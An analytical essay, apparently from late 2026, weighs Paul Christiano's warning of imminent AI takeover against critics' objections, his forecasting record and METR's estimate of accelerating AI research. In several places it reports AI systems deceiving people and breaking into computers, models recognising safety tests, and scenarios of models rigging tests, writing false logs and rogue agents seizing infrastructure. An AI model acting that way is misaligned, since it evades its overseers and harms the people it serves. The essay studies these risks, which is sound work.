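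Mowshowitz's main objection, however, would stand even if the plan worked. In *Being Against Handoverism*, published on 4 December, Mowshowitz (2026) asked how far the plans of Anthropic and the other AI companies amount to letting their own AI systems take over the world "for the right reasons". He calls this handoverism. He believes most of the companies' leaders have nothing better, though they know that people deeply dislike the idea, and he titled one section "'Handoff Is Not the Plan' Is Not a Plan". In his account, the leaders talk vaguely about doing something democratic and hope to figure it out later with the help of the new, wiser AI systems.

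Christiano fears that alignment will fail and AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Mowshowitz also worries about what happens if alignment succeeds and people leave one decision after another to aligned systems. This would not be a takeover by Christiano's definition, but it could still end the human self-determination he wants to protect. Whether it did would depend largely on whether people could take the decisions back if they changed their minds.

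They therefore favor different remedies. Christiano wants time to improve security and safeguards, and presumably expects development to resume. Mowshowitz wrote that he knows of only one plan that avoids handoverism and isn't at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI. He also said it would be really good if someone came up with a better plan, so he holds this view for want of an alternative. His view would explain the extra condition in his summary of the pause, since someone who sees no good plan for superintelligence has little reason to want a restart date.

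Mowshowitz still has not given up hope. His 26 November issue opened with a Thanksgiving list of what he was grateful for, including that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". He also recommended the interview again and linked to the Toronto lectures, though he said it already felt like long ago.

### Is his agreement independent evidence?

Mowshowitz's agreement makes the warning more convincing only if he might have disagreed. He did not get his views from the November lectures, as he was already arguing for stopping on 2 November and was alarmed about the pace of research by 5 November. His interest in these questions goes back much further. The contents list of 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a long interview from 2024, includes sections on the major labs' safety plans, whether worried people should work at those labs, and the campaign to pause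 AI.

But Mowshowitz and Christiano read the same reports and draw on the same body of argument, much of it developed on LessWrong. Both cite the Hugging Face attack. If METR had overestimated how fast AI research is speeding up, or if the attack were better evidence about OpenAI's security than about its models, both men would be wrong.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that Christiano's warning is broadly right. Mowshowitz already held the premises, so suppose he would endorse the warning 95% of the time if it were right and 85% of the time if it were wrong. His endorsement should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 11%. If a sceptic would endorse the warning 50% of the time if it were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong, the sceptic's endorsement should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36%.

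Mowshowitz is a tough reviewer. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, his post on an earlier debate about AI that improves itself, he called the discussion interesting but "often frustrating", and he told Scott Alexander that many of his arguments were poor by Alexander's own standards. But his complaint was that Alexander was too wary of people who demand a stop, so his praise for a warning and a call to pause is unsurprising. It would have been much more informative if he had said Christiano was exaggerating.

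## What do journalists who distrust such warnings object to?

Few of the journalists who distrust warnings like Christiano's answered him by name. Two who did objected to his conduct. Dellinger asked whether he was doing enough, and Wilkins objected to his seat at OpenAI. Field and Gibbs mostly reported what he said. Wells began his article by saying it was hard to believe he was writing it, but then took the warning seriously.

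The best-known sceptics had made their case two months earlier, in response to warnings from a junior employee and some very rich executives, so some of their objections fit Christiano poorly. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, announced on X that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X alone, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Within a week the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for a slowdown.

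### Does talk of a takeover distract from present harms?

In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, Natasha Lennard (2026) wrote that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does through data centres and AI weapons. She saw little point in guessing whether the chief executives were sincere, since the talk is convenient for them either way. She also found the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

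Critics have complained for years that such warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk, called for a halt to AI development. New Lines Magazine's *ai hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* recounts that Reuters cited critics who accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of problems such as racist and sexist bias. In May 2026 the sociologist Alex Hanna complained on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 about a speaker who mentioned data centres and labour in asides and spent most of his time on doom.

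Branko Marcetic gave the most detail in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*, published on 24 September 2026. He retold a CNN report about an analyst at a US special operations command who used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also partly blamed trust in Palantir's targeting tool Maven for an attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. By his account, military staff had cut target selection from hours to a few minutes and assumed the tool would catch any mistakes. He thought AI was already dangerous because it makes errors and people are rushing to use it everywhere. He still wanted the Hugging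 Face attack investigated and thought rogue agents were worth worrying about.

None of this makes a takeover less likely. The ship incident even supports part of Christiano's argument, his worry that AI systems will confuse people about what is happening. A chatbot's unintentional error nearly led the US military to act on false information. People caught the error by checking the report, but a deceptive system would have tried to make its story hold up when checked.

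The distraction argument also includes a testable claim about attention. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This is good evidence about what individuals worry about, but weaker evidence about institutions with a fixed amount of time, such as a congressional committee that has to divide its hearings between superintelligence and military targeting.

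The AI companies seem to have feared that the extinction warnings would add to the public's existing dislike of data centres. Axios reported on 10 September that they were "in full panic". In the worst case, both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, welcomed the same possibility. He is sure that AI will not exterminate the human race, but thinks the idea that it could may help the movement against big tech. This alliance is risky for campaigners who think the fear is groundless, since they could lose supporters every time a predicted date passes. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, argues that the risks of extinction and of more ordinary catastrophes are both reasons why private companies should not have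 this much power.

Lennard's complaint has some force against Christiano's remedy. A pause in algorithm research would leave today's chatbots in use, so it wouldn't have prevented the false report about the ship. It also wouldn't stop anyone from building data centres, and companies that couldn't improve their algorithms might buy more computing power instead. But a rule that someone must check every AI-written intelligence report would do very little about an intelligence explosion, so addressing both dangers would require two sets of laws.

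### Who gains from the warnings?

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued on 16 September, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, that such warnings are good for business. Stories about rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors, because a product that might destroy civilisation must be powerful. Zeteo published the essay alongside one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real. The Canadian commentator Jon Liedtke (2026) suspected a different motive, and warned in *AI Whiplash* that large companies use the panic for regulatory capture, getting the government to write rules that suit them and keep competitors out.

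Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who has long argued that AI is a financial bubble, thinks the buzz around OpenAI and Anthropic has left the world's debt markets dangerously dependent on the two companies (*AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, 2026). Both companies need money, so they need lenders to keep believing in their products.

But if the September warnings were advertising, they worked badly. Lennard herself noted that AI stocks had fallen, and Axios described a panic, which is not how companies usually react to a successful campaign. Mark Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, wrote on 2 October that popular opinion had quickly settled on the view that AI is a paper tiger, the opposite of what an advertiser would want. Marx could reply that a bad week for the stocks doesn't rule out a long-term benefit, and Lennard pointed out that the people who profit from AI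 are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

Sumner's position is more useful than either extreme. He thinks the leaders of AI companies may well be liars and that their products could still cause a worldwide disaster. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way, and listeners should keep the view they held before hearing it rather than conclude that the danger is small.

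Christiano's warnings would be odd marketing, because he is asking companies to stop work that makes their products better. The objection that such warnings lead to regulation favoring large companies applies to him a little better. Security good enough to keep out foreign spies is expensive, and a company with billions to spend can afford it more easily than a small competitor, so a law based on his proposal might leave the largest companies with fewer rivals. That is a reason to write the law carefully, but it has no bearing on whether thieves could steal the algorithms today.

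No AI company is among the partners of his lectures either. The AI Safety Foundation lists the partners as itself, the insurer Manulife, the Global Risk Institute and the telecoms company TELUS.

### His seat at OpenAI

More specifically, these journalists charge that Christiano has a conflict of interest. They paid little attention to the details, but readers of his *personal statement on joining the openai board* questioned him about them in September, before the lectures.

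On money, Christiano replied that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now. The standard exit agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021 was more awkward, because it included a promise not to disparage the company. He told readers that he had never addressed this publicly. A reader who had praised him called it evidence against his willingness to blow the whistle, then read his long explanation and found it "pretty reasonable". OpenAI said in 2024 that it was releasing former employees from such promises.

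Another reader, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, was the harshest critic. This reader wrote that the connection had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave "in low-integrity ways", and took his appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. A third reader was less troubled and saw a sensible division of labour, in which some people give up speaking freely to influence an institution from within and others stay independent.

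Marx's theory implies that someone close to OpenAI would exaggerate the danger, whereas these readers expect such a person to play it down. One of them noted that Christiano was already writing more softly than he would have if he weren't a director. The November warnings count against the readers' prediction, since he gave them two months after becoming a director.

Both biases could operate at once, though. Someone with ties to the industry might speak frankly about the dangers of AI but avoid blaming any particular company. Christiano partly fits this description, since in his September statement he faulted the whole industry and declined to single out OpenAI. But on CNN, his main example was an attack by one of OpenAI's models.

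OpenAI benefits from Christiano's presence even when he is blunt. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" and said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthened its governance. A company with a well-known critic on its board looks more responsible, whether or not it takes his advice.

Christiano told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen, which makes clear that the board hasn't adopted his views, but his board seat was still bound to feature in the coverage. Constantin began her headline with "OpenAI board member", and the conflict of interest is a large part of why a lecture on alignment made the news.

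The disclaimer also leaves Dellinger's question open. Christiano's committee can halt the release of a model, but one reader objected that most of the danger comes from training and from using models inside the company. The research he wants to stop happens before any release. The memorandum with California's Attorney General gives the committee power over "mitigation measures", which may or may not cover research. The foundation's board can also replace the company's directors at any time, according to another reader, so in principle it has plenty of leverage. Christiano hasn't said whether he has asked his fellow board members for the pause he recommended to Patel, or what they answered if he did.

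### Does it matter where the belief came from?

In September Ed Zitron, the science writer Adam Becker and the computer scientist Cal Newport traced the warnings to what they see as a quasi-religious movement. Much of the early argument about AI takeover did come from a small community around LessWrong, which has discussed it for well over a decade. Christiano is one of its best-known members. Lennard heard "theological overtones" in the usual story, in which humanity crosses a threshold into either destruction or salvation.

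In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October, the science writer Philip Ball blamed the industry more than the community. He argued that technology companies have drawn on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. Journalists, in his view, then assume the people who make the technology must know best. He was dismayed by how little anyone had examined where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and he thought the proper reply was to reject the framing rather than argue about the probabilities.

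A belief can come from a strange source and still be true. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and biblical prophecy, but nobody judges the law of gravitation by his other beliefs. If an AI system does hide its misbehaviour to avoid punishment, it doesn't matter that people on a web forum were the first to worry about it.

The origin of a belief affects how strongly other people's agreement supports it. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is much more likely to choose a career in alignment than someone who thinks the idea is silly, so a survey of alignment researchers would find a lot of worry whether or not the danger was real. Hinton's worry is harder to explain this way, because he spent his career building neural networks and became alarmed late. Ball acknowledges that Hinton is no "mere foot soldier" and reports that Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of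 more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

Ball's point about expertise is stronger when applied to each step of Christiano's argument separately. Christiano helped to develop the training methods he is worried about, so his opinion on whether they teach models to cheat deserves a lot of weight. He also has some security experience from his government work. But he has no special authority on whether a frightened government would act in time, or on how ordinary people would behave if an AI system set them against each other.

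The comparison with religion fits Christiano less well. The hope that AI systems will solve alignment themselves during the intelligence explosion, which Patel summarised, somewhat resembles a belief in salvation. But Christiano regards that as a gamble on systems nobody can yet trust, and he asked for better computer security in the meantime.

### What evidence does he offer?

Marx wrote that a superintelligence turning on its creators sounds like the plot of a science fiction film. Marx's joke reflects a fair demand for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, approached the matter through the nature of intelligence.

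Christiano does have some evidence from the Hugging Face attack and from the test in which an agent invented a second user to vouch for its malicious code. These cases show that AI systems sometimes deceive people and break into computers without anyone asking them to. Commentators disagree about how much they prove. Marcetic linked to a Wall Street Journal opinion piece arguing that the Hugging Face hack had been overstated. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has held on to anything important against people determined to take it back, so Christiano relies for that part of his argument on a forecast of what much more capable systems could do.

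Sceptics are also right to be wary of his argument because it can look as if nothing would count against it. He treats a model's misbehaviour in a test as evidence of danger, but when a model behaves well, he replies that it may have recognised the test.

It is reasonable, up to a point, to give a failed safety test more weight than a passed one. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a certain model is misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned model would pass a safety test 90% of the time, because it usually notices the test, and that a well-aligned model would pass 99% of the time. A failure should then raise the listener's estimate from 50% to about 91%, while a pass should lower it only to about 48%. But a pass must still lower it a little, so if a model passed hundreds of varied tests, including tests it couldn't distinguish from ordinary work, and Christiano didn't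 change his estimate, the sceptics would be right to object.

Researchers can also measure how often models recognise tests, so that part of the argument can be checked. But nobody could observe the final step, a successful takeover, until it was too late to act on what they saw. Waiting for direct proof therefore in effect means doing nothing, and the alternative is to act on indirect evidence that will sometimes be wrong.

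### Why aren't people more frightened?

Alex Wennerberg (2026) published *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* on his website on 11 November, the last day of the lectures. His targets were Hubinger, Shlegeris and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had just updated its timelines. At a talk for Marx's new book, *Hyperscale*, Wennerberg had asked why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" meant to promote AI products. Wennerberg is kinder to the researchers: he presumes that they are sincere and uncorrupted, declines to judge whether they are right, and asks why they have such trouble convincing people that they mean it.

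Wennerberg objects that the researchers don't behave like people who expect to die. Hubinger mentioned human extinction casually, like a piece of trivia about his workplace. The AI Futures Project remarked that if its scenario came about, "we're in a very bad position". Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, wondered what state of mind leads someone to expect an apocalypse and respond with a long, carefully worded tweet. Wennerberg says he would be frantic if he believed there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year. He contrasts the researchers with members of the protest group Stop AI, who have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters and whose sincerity nobody doubts, though people may call them mad.

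Wennerberg also suggests that the researchers secretly enjoy the drama. The AI Futures Project describes a future it calls Plan S, in which people don't build superintelligence, and sets it aside as unrealistic. It prefers Plan A, in which humanity takes until 2040 to get alignment right and then switches on a superintelligence while people count down at an "End Of The World Party". Wennerberg thinks the group rejects Plan S partly because it is dull. A simpler explanation is that the forecasters doubt governments could enforce a permanent ban.

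The complaint about tone is also hard to satisfy. Doctors give bad news calmly, and patients don't take the calm as a sign of insincerity. If the researchers shouted, critics could easily dismiss them, as Wennerberg partly dismisses the Stop AI activists when he says they seem to have been driven "a little bit mad".

It also isn't obvious that the public is unmoved. In September, people who rarely talk about AI were asking Merchant whether it was going to kill everyone. Three weeks later, Sumner thought most people had decided the warning was a bluff. Both could be right, since 142 million views show that people noticed the warning but don't show whether they believed it.

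Christiano began with his conclusion, avoiding the fault Wennerberg describes of burying it under qualifications, and at least one experienced journalist went home shaken. But his career looks a lot like Hubinger's, which Wennerberg finds very peculiar. Hubinger came to terms with a possible apocalypse by taking a safety job at a leading AI company. By Wennerberg's reasoning, Christiano could prove his sincerity by resigning in protest, but he would then lose his place on the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

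## How much weight should Christiano's record carry?

Some people took the warning seriously partly because it came from Christiano. On 17 November, Häggström called him one of the world's most respected and qualified AI safety researchers and said that his words "carry considerable weight". Häggström had written a week earlier that recent events were shortening his estimates of how soon AI would transform the world, and the interview shortened them further. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) had instead stressed Christiano's past views, describing him as someone who had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

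Häggström was trusting an expert. Semafor's description suggests another reason to listen: a warning means more from someone who used to be calm.

### Was he ever an optimist?

Readers of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued in September about how optimistic he had been. One called him an "optimistic counterweight" to people sounding the alarm, and another replied that he had never really played that part in public. A third, who had followed the field since about 2010, remembered Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, as two leading thinkers. Yudkowsky thought alignment was so hard that it needed new theory, while Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance of aligning AI built by ordinary methods. So he was an optimist by the standards of AI safety researchers, which doesn't require much optimism.

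His numbers fit that description. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the Bankless podcast in spring 2023 that there was maybe a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level. Semafor was right that he expected gradual change, but someone confident that people would make the technology safe would not give even odds of doom.

He was less worried about takeover in particular. In April 2023 he posted a breakdown of his estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. He saw a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That included 22 percentage points for takeover, nine for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15 for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia. The "50-50" of 2023 and the "coin flip" of 2026 refer to different events,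 so they don't show that his view stayed the same.

### What he got right and wrong

In a 2016 essay, "Prosaic AI alignment", Christiano argued that people might build AI as capable as humans without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and that researchers should learn to align the kind of system they already had. This has held up very well. The models that alarm him in 2026 are large neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning, and both ideas are much older than the essay.

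In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had a long written debate about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky's favourite example was the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Earlier machines didn't fly, then one did, and he doubted that anyone could have predicted it from trends in the travel industry. Christiano's view, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra explained it at the time, was that AI had already had its first flight. He thought new technologies start as poor prototypes and change the world only after years of investment, as airliners did decades after the Wrights. His view allowed for very fast progress at the end, but implied that people would see a lot of strange and profitable AI first.

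Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on because they expected much the same from the next few years. They eventually published forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In February 2022, Christiano put the chance that an AI system could win gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard at the 2025 contest, with 35 points out of 42.

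Since Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, a listener who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is a modest shift, and it has more to do with the speed of progress than with its shape. Google DeepMind's systems had earned a silver-level score in 2024, one point short of gold, so the improvement came in steps and simply came sooner than Christiano expected. (He also gave 4% to an AI system solving the hardest problem of a contest by 2025, and there he did better. The 2025 system got full marks on five problems and failed the sixth.)

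Christiano's best forecast may be about misbehaviour. In a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), he described what a model might do to get a high score: flatter people, rig the tests of its own code, write false logs, or compromise a server so that nobody could work out what had gone wrong. If people punished it, it might learn to behave, or to misbehave only where they were unlikely to notice. He didn't know which would happen, but he said that if these problems were real, there would probably be clear experimental evidence in advance. The attack on Hugging Face and the agent that invented a second user both look a lot like what he described.

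In the same talk, Christiano didn't expect a takeover before AI had visibly changed the economy. He set his story in a world where AI systems already ran factories, warehouses and most investment firms, and would do the fighting in a war, before anything bad happened. In the podcast scenario that Häggström summarised, a group of rogue agents take control of the AI company that built them, copy themselves outside it, seize the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the government. Christiano thinks this could happen within a year, in which case people would lose most of the long period of visible change he once expected.

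Mowshowitz quotes Christiano telling Patel that he was "generally very happy" with many of his past AI predictions. That assessment is fair for his predictions about what AI would look like and how it would misbehave, but too generous for those about speed. His 2018 forecast that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year is now at risk of failing too. The economy has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years, so if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and soon sets off a one-year doubling, he will have been wrong about the question he was best known for.

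### What changed after 2023

| Event | Estimate in 2023 | Estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, allowing for efforts to prevent it | 15% by systems that people build, plus 7% by later systems that AI builds; no date | 15% within three years |
| Takeover without such efforts | about 50% by systems that people build; no date | about 50% within three years, at full speed |
| AI far beyond human ability | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | about a third within one year, if nobody slows down |

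Christiano's takeover percentages are nearly the same in 2026 as in 2023, but he has now added a three-year timeframe to estimates that previously had no date.

The 2023 forecast in the last row comes from his first appearance on the Dwarkesh Podcast that October, when Patel asked about AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures its energy. A 15% chance spread evenly over the seven years to 2030 is about 2.3% a year, and Christiano's new figure for the coming year is roughly 14 times that. The questions differ a little, and the new figure assumes that nobody slows down, but those differences can't plausibly explain most of the gap.

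In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance of such powerful AI by 2030 and a 22% chance of takeover, which together imply roughly a 3% chance of takeover this decade. In September 2026 he gave 4% for the next twelve months alone. Powerful AI that arrived early would presumably be more dangerous, but even a 50% chance of takeover in that case would have put his 2023 total through 2030 at only 7.5%.

He also became more certain that the problem is hard. In 2023 he told a commenter that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would turn out to be, and little sympathy for people who were confident either way. By September 2026 he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless they had more robust alignment.

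Christiano's proposed remedy became more drastic within two months. In September he listed several steps companies could take on their own, including sharing evidence about risk, agreeing on safety standards and, in brackets, slowing development "as necessary". In November he wanted them to stop some of their most valuable research immediately.

But the rise in his one-year estimate over those two months, from 4% to about 10%, is within the noise he has admitted to. He warned readers in 2023 that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next without having learned anything. That swing multiplies the odds by about four, while the rise from 4% to 10% multiplies them by only 2.7. The change since 2023 in how soon he expects superintelligence is far too large for such noise to explain.

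### Did he follow the facts or his colleagues?

A moderate's change of mind is good evidence if new facts caused it, but much weaker evidence if he was following the mood around him. Christiano's September statement does well on this test. Three years earlier, he had described the kind of evidence to expect if the danger was real. Some of that evidence appeared in July 2026, and in September he cited "recent incidents" as a reason for concern.

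November is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that many people were rethinking their timelines in response to METR's report on AI research, and named the AI Futures Project and Christiano as the two prominent examples. Patel also revised his forecast. People who read the same report ought to move in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone copied anyone else, but it adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

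The philosopher Dan Williams wrote in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that many people in AI safety and the communities around it have "coalesced" around the view that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then transform the world. One of his links for the second claim goes to Christiano's podcast interview.

Some of those who agree with Christiano are partly repeating what they learned from him. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, treats his public writing as the main set of arguments that changed how alignment researchers saw their subject. One reader commented under his September statement that they often wonder "what does Paul think about this development or idea?" and asked whose posts might be the closest substitute.

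It would help to know exactly when he changed his mind. Another reader had the impression that he largely stopped commenting on LessWrong around the time he joined the government, so outsiders can't easily tell whether his views changed gradually as evidence came in or mostly at the end, when everyone else's did.

Christiano may also know things he can't share. If something he saw on OpenAI's safety committee raised his estimate, listeners have a reason to trust him beyond his public arguments. But they can't tell whether that happened, and in September he based his case on public evidence.

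If Christiano has no private information, giving weight to both his reputation and his reasons risks counting the same evidence twice. Häggström gave weight to Christiano's standing and then went through his reasons. Someone who has checked those reasons and found them convincing shouldn't add much for Christiano's reputation, because he presumably believes the conclusion for the same reasons. His reputation should matter most where a listener can't check his reasons.

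### Is he still too slow, or now too fast?

Christiano's past mistakes about speed can support opposite conclusions. He may still be too slow, or the surprise may have made him overcorrect.

Most other forecasters made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. AI company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

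One well-known forecast of fast AI progress also overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. If Christiano overestimates the pace by as much as they did, something he expects in 12 months will take 16 to 18. If he is as wrong as the company leaders at their worst, it will take 36 months, which is still within the three years he gave in Toronto.

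Public predictions with a date on them do worse. AI Forecast Ledger grades only the most attention-getting ones, and of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold came true. Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was among the failures. This is partly selection, since a forecast of something astonishing next year makes headlines, unlike a forecast of a 15% chance by 2030. Christiano's 2023 numbers were the kind that don't make headlines, but his November ones are the kind that do. They are harder to grade than Musk's, though, because a single year's outcome can't prove a one-in-three chance wrong.

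Williams notes that each view he lists combines a claim about the direction of AI with a claim about its speed and scale. Christiano's record is a good reason to trust him on direction, but a much weaker reason to prefer 12 months to, say, 30.

### Where does his expertise end?

The Ledger also lists a failed prediction by Hinton, the host of the Toronto lectures. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Few people knew more about neural networks, but the forecast also depended on how hospitals work and what else radiologists do.

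Christiano made a similar point about himself in 2023, writing that only one of his estimates, the 15% for a takeover by AI systems that people build, had much to do with his day job. He didn't recommend that anyone defer to him on that estimate, and definitely not on the others.

His 2026 warning depends even more on subjects outside alignment, such as whether software could overthrow a government with an army. The OpenAI Foundation points to his experience under two administrations, but it is not clear why that would make him a better judge of coups than a military historian.

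Even on AI itself, a listener who wants to defer to experts has to choose among them. In late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's figure is about 10% a year, less than a third of the probability Christiano gives for superintelligence in the coming year if nobody slows down. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their estimates wasn't huge, and that the world needs a sensible plan at either probability.

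## Could superintelligence arrive within a year?

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 combines two forecasts, that AI systems will take over AI research within months and that the research will then go much faster. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who has modelled intelligence explosions, warned readers not to confuse the two. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before made him much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

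### How research could speed itself up

Davidson describes a loop in which better models do more research, that research adds to a company's total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He asks whether the loop would speed up even if the company bought no more chips.

Christiano acknowledged two obstacles, harder problems and limited computing power. Computing power could matter a great deal, because even a million AI researchers can test only as many ideas as their chips allow. Experiments also take time, and even very capable researchers would have to wait six weeks for a six-week training run to finish. Davidson adds that the value of some training methods may be apparent only in very large runs, in which case a company limited to its present scale might never discover them.

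If a company's AI systems did all its research on a fixed set of chips, each doubling of its software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose the first doubling took six months. If the second needed one and a half times as much work, twice as many researchers would finish it in 6 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 4.5 months. If it needed three times as much work, they would take nine months.

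| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling needs 1.5 times the work of the last | 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Each doubling needs 3 times the work of the last | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 30.4 | 79 |
| 1.5 times the work, but chips are so scarce that twice the researchers get only 1.4 times as much done | 6 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 35 |

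If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the loop accelerates and on paper would pass through infinitely many doublings by month 24, though a real one would hit some limit first. If each takes three times as much work, progress slows, although the software is still improving. The case with scarce chips has the same problems to solve as the accelerating case, but the shortage alone makes progress slow down instead. This is why people who agree about almost everything else can disagree so much about this.

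Even an accelerating loop can miss Christiano's deadline. The fastest company in the table has completed only two doublings after ten and a half months. If its first doubling had taken two months instead of six, it would in theory have completed all its doublings in eight months. A one-year forecast therefore depends on how fast research is already moving when AI takes it over.

Davidson thinks the recent speed-up shows that one link in the loop is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in models greatly increased the research work they could do. Anthropic's research also roughly doubled its pace without running short of chips, which he says rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks that he has seen economists endorse. But scarce computing power could still begin to slow research as the pace rises a little further, and he always considered that the most plausible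 version of the worry.

### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, four days before the first Toronto lecture. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

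The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. The Chinese news site ifeng explained that most of these tests have clear goals and answers that can be checked. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's figure of 1.9 times is the ratio of these two rates.

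The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and when METR varied the choices in its analysis, such as how to estimate the difficulty of the tests, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

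The claim in Patel's chapter title that "AI progress doubled" is too broad, because METR studied only one company and tasks with clear goals. An index rising twice as fast also doesn't mean that the models became useful twice as fast, because a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness.

Christiano's argument depends on AI itself having caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and stressed how unsure it was. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, that share means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the true speed-up were only 1.3 times, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times. METR also thought that other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

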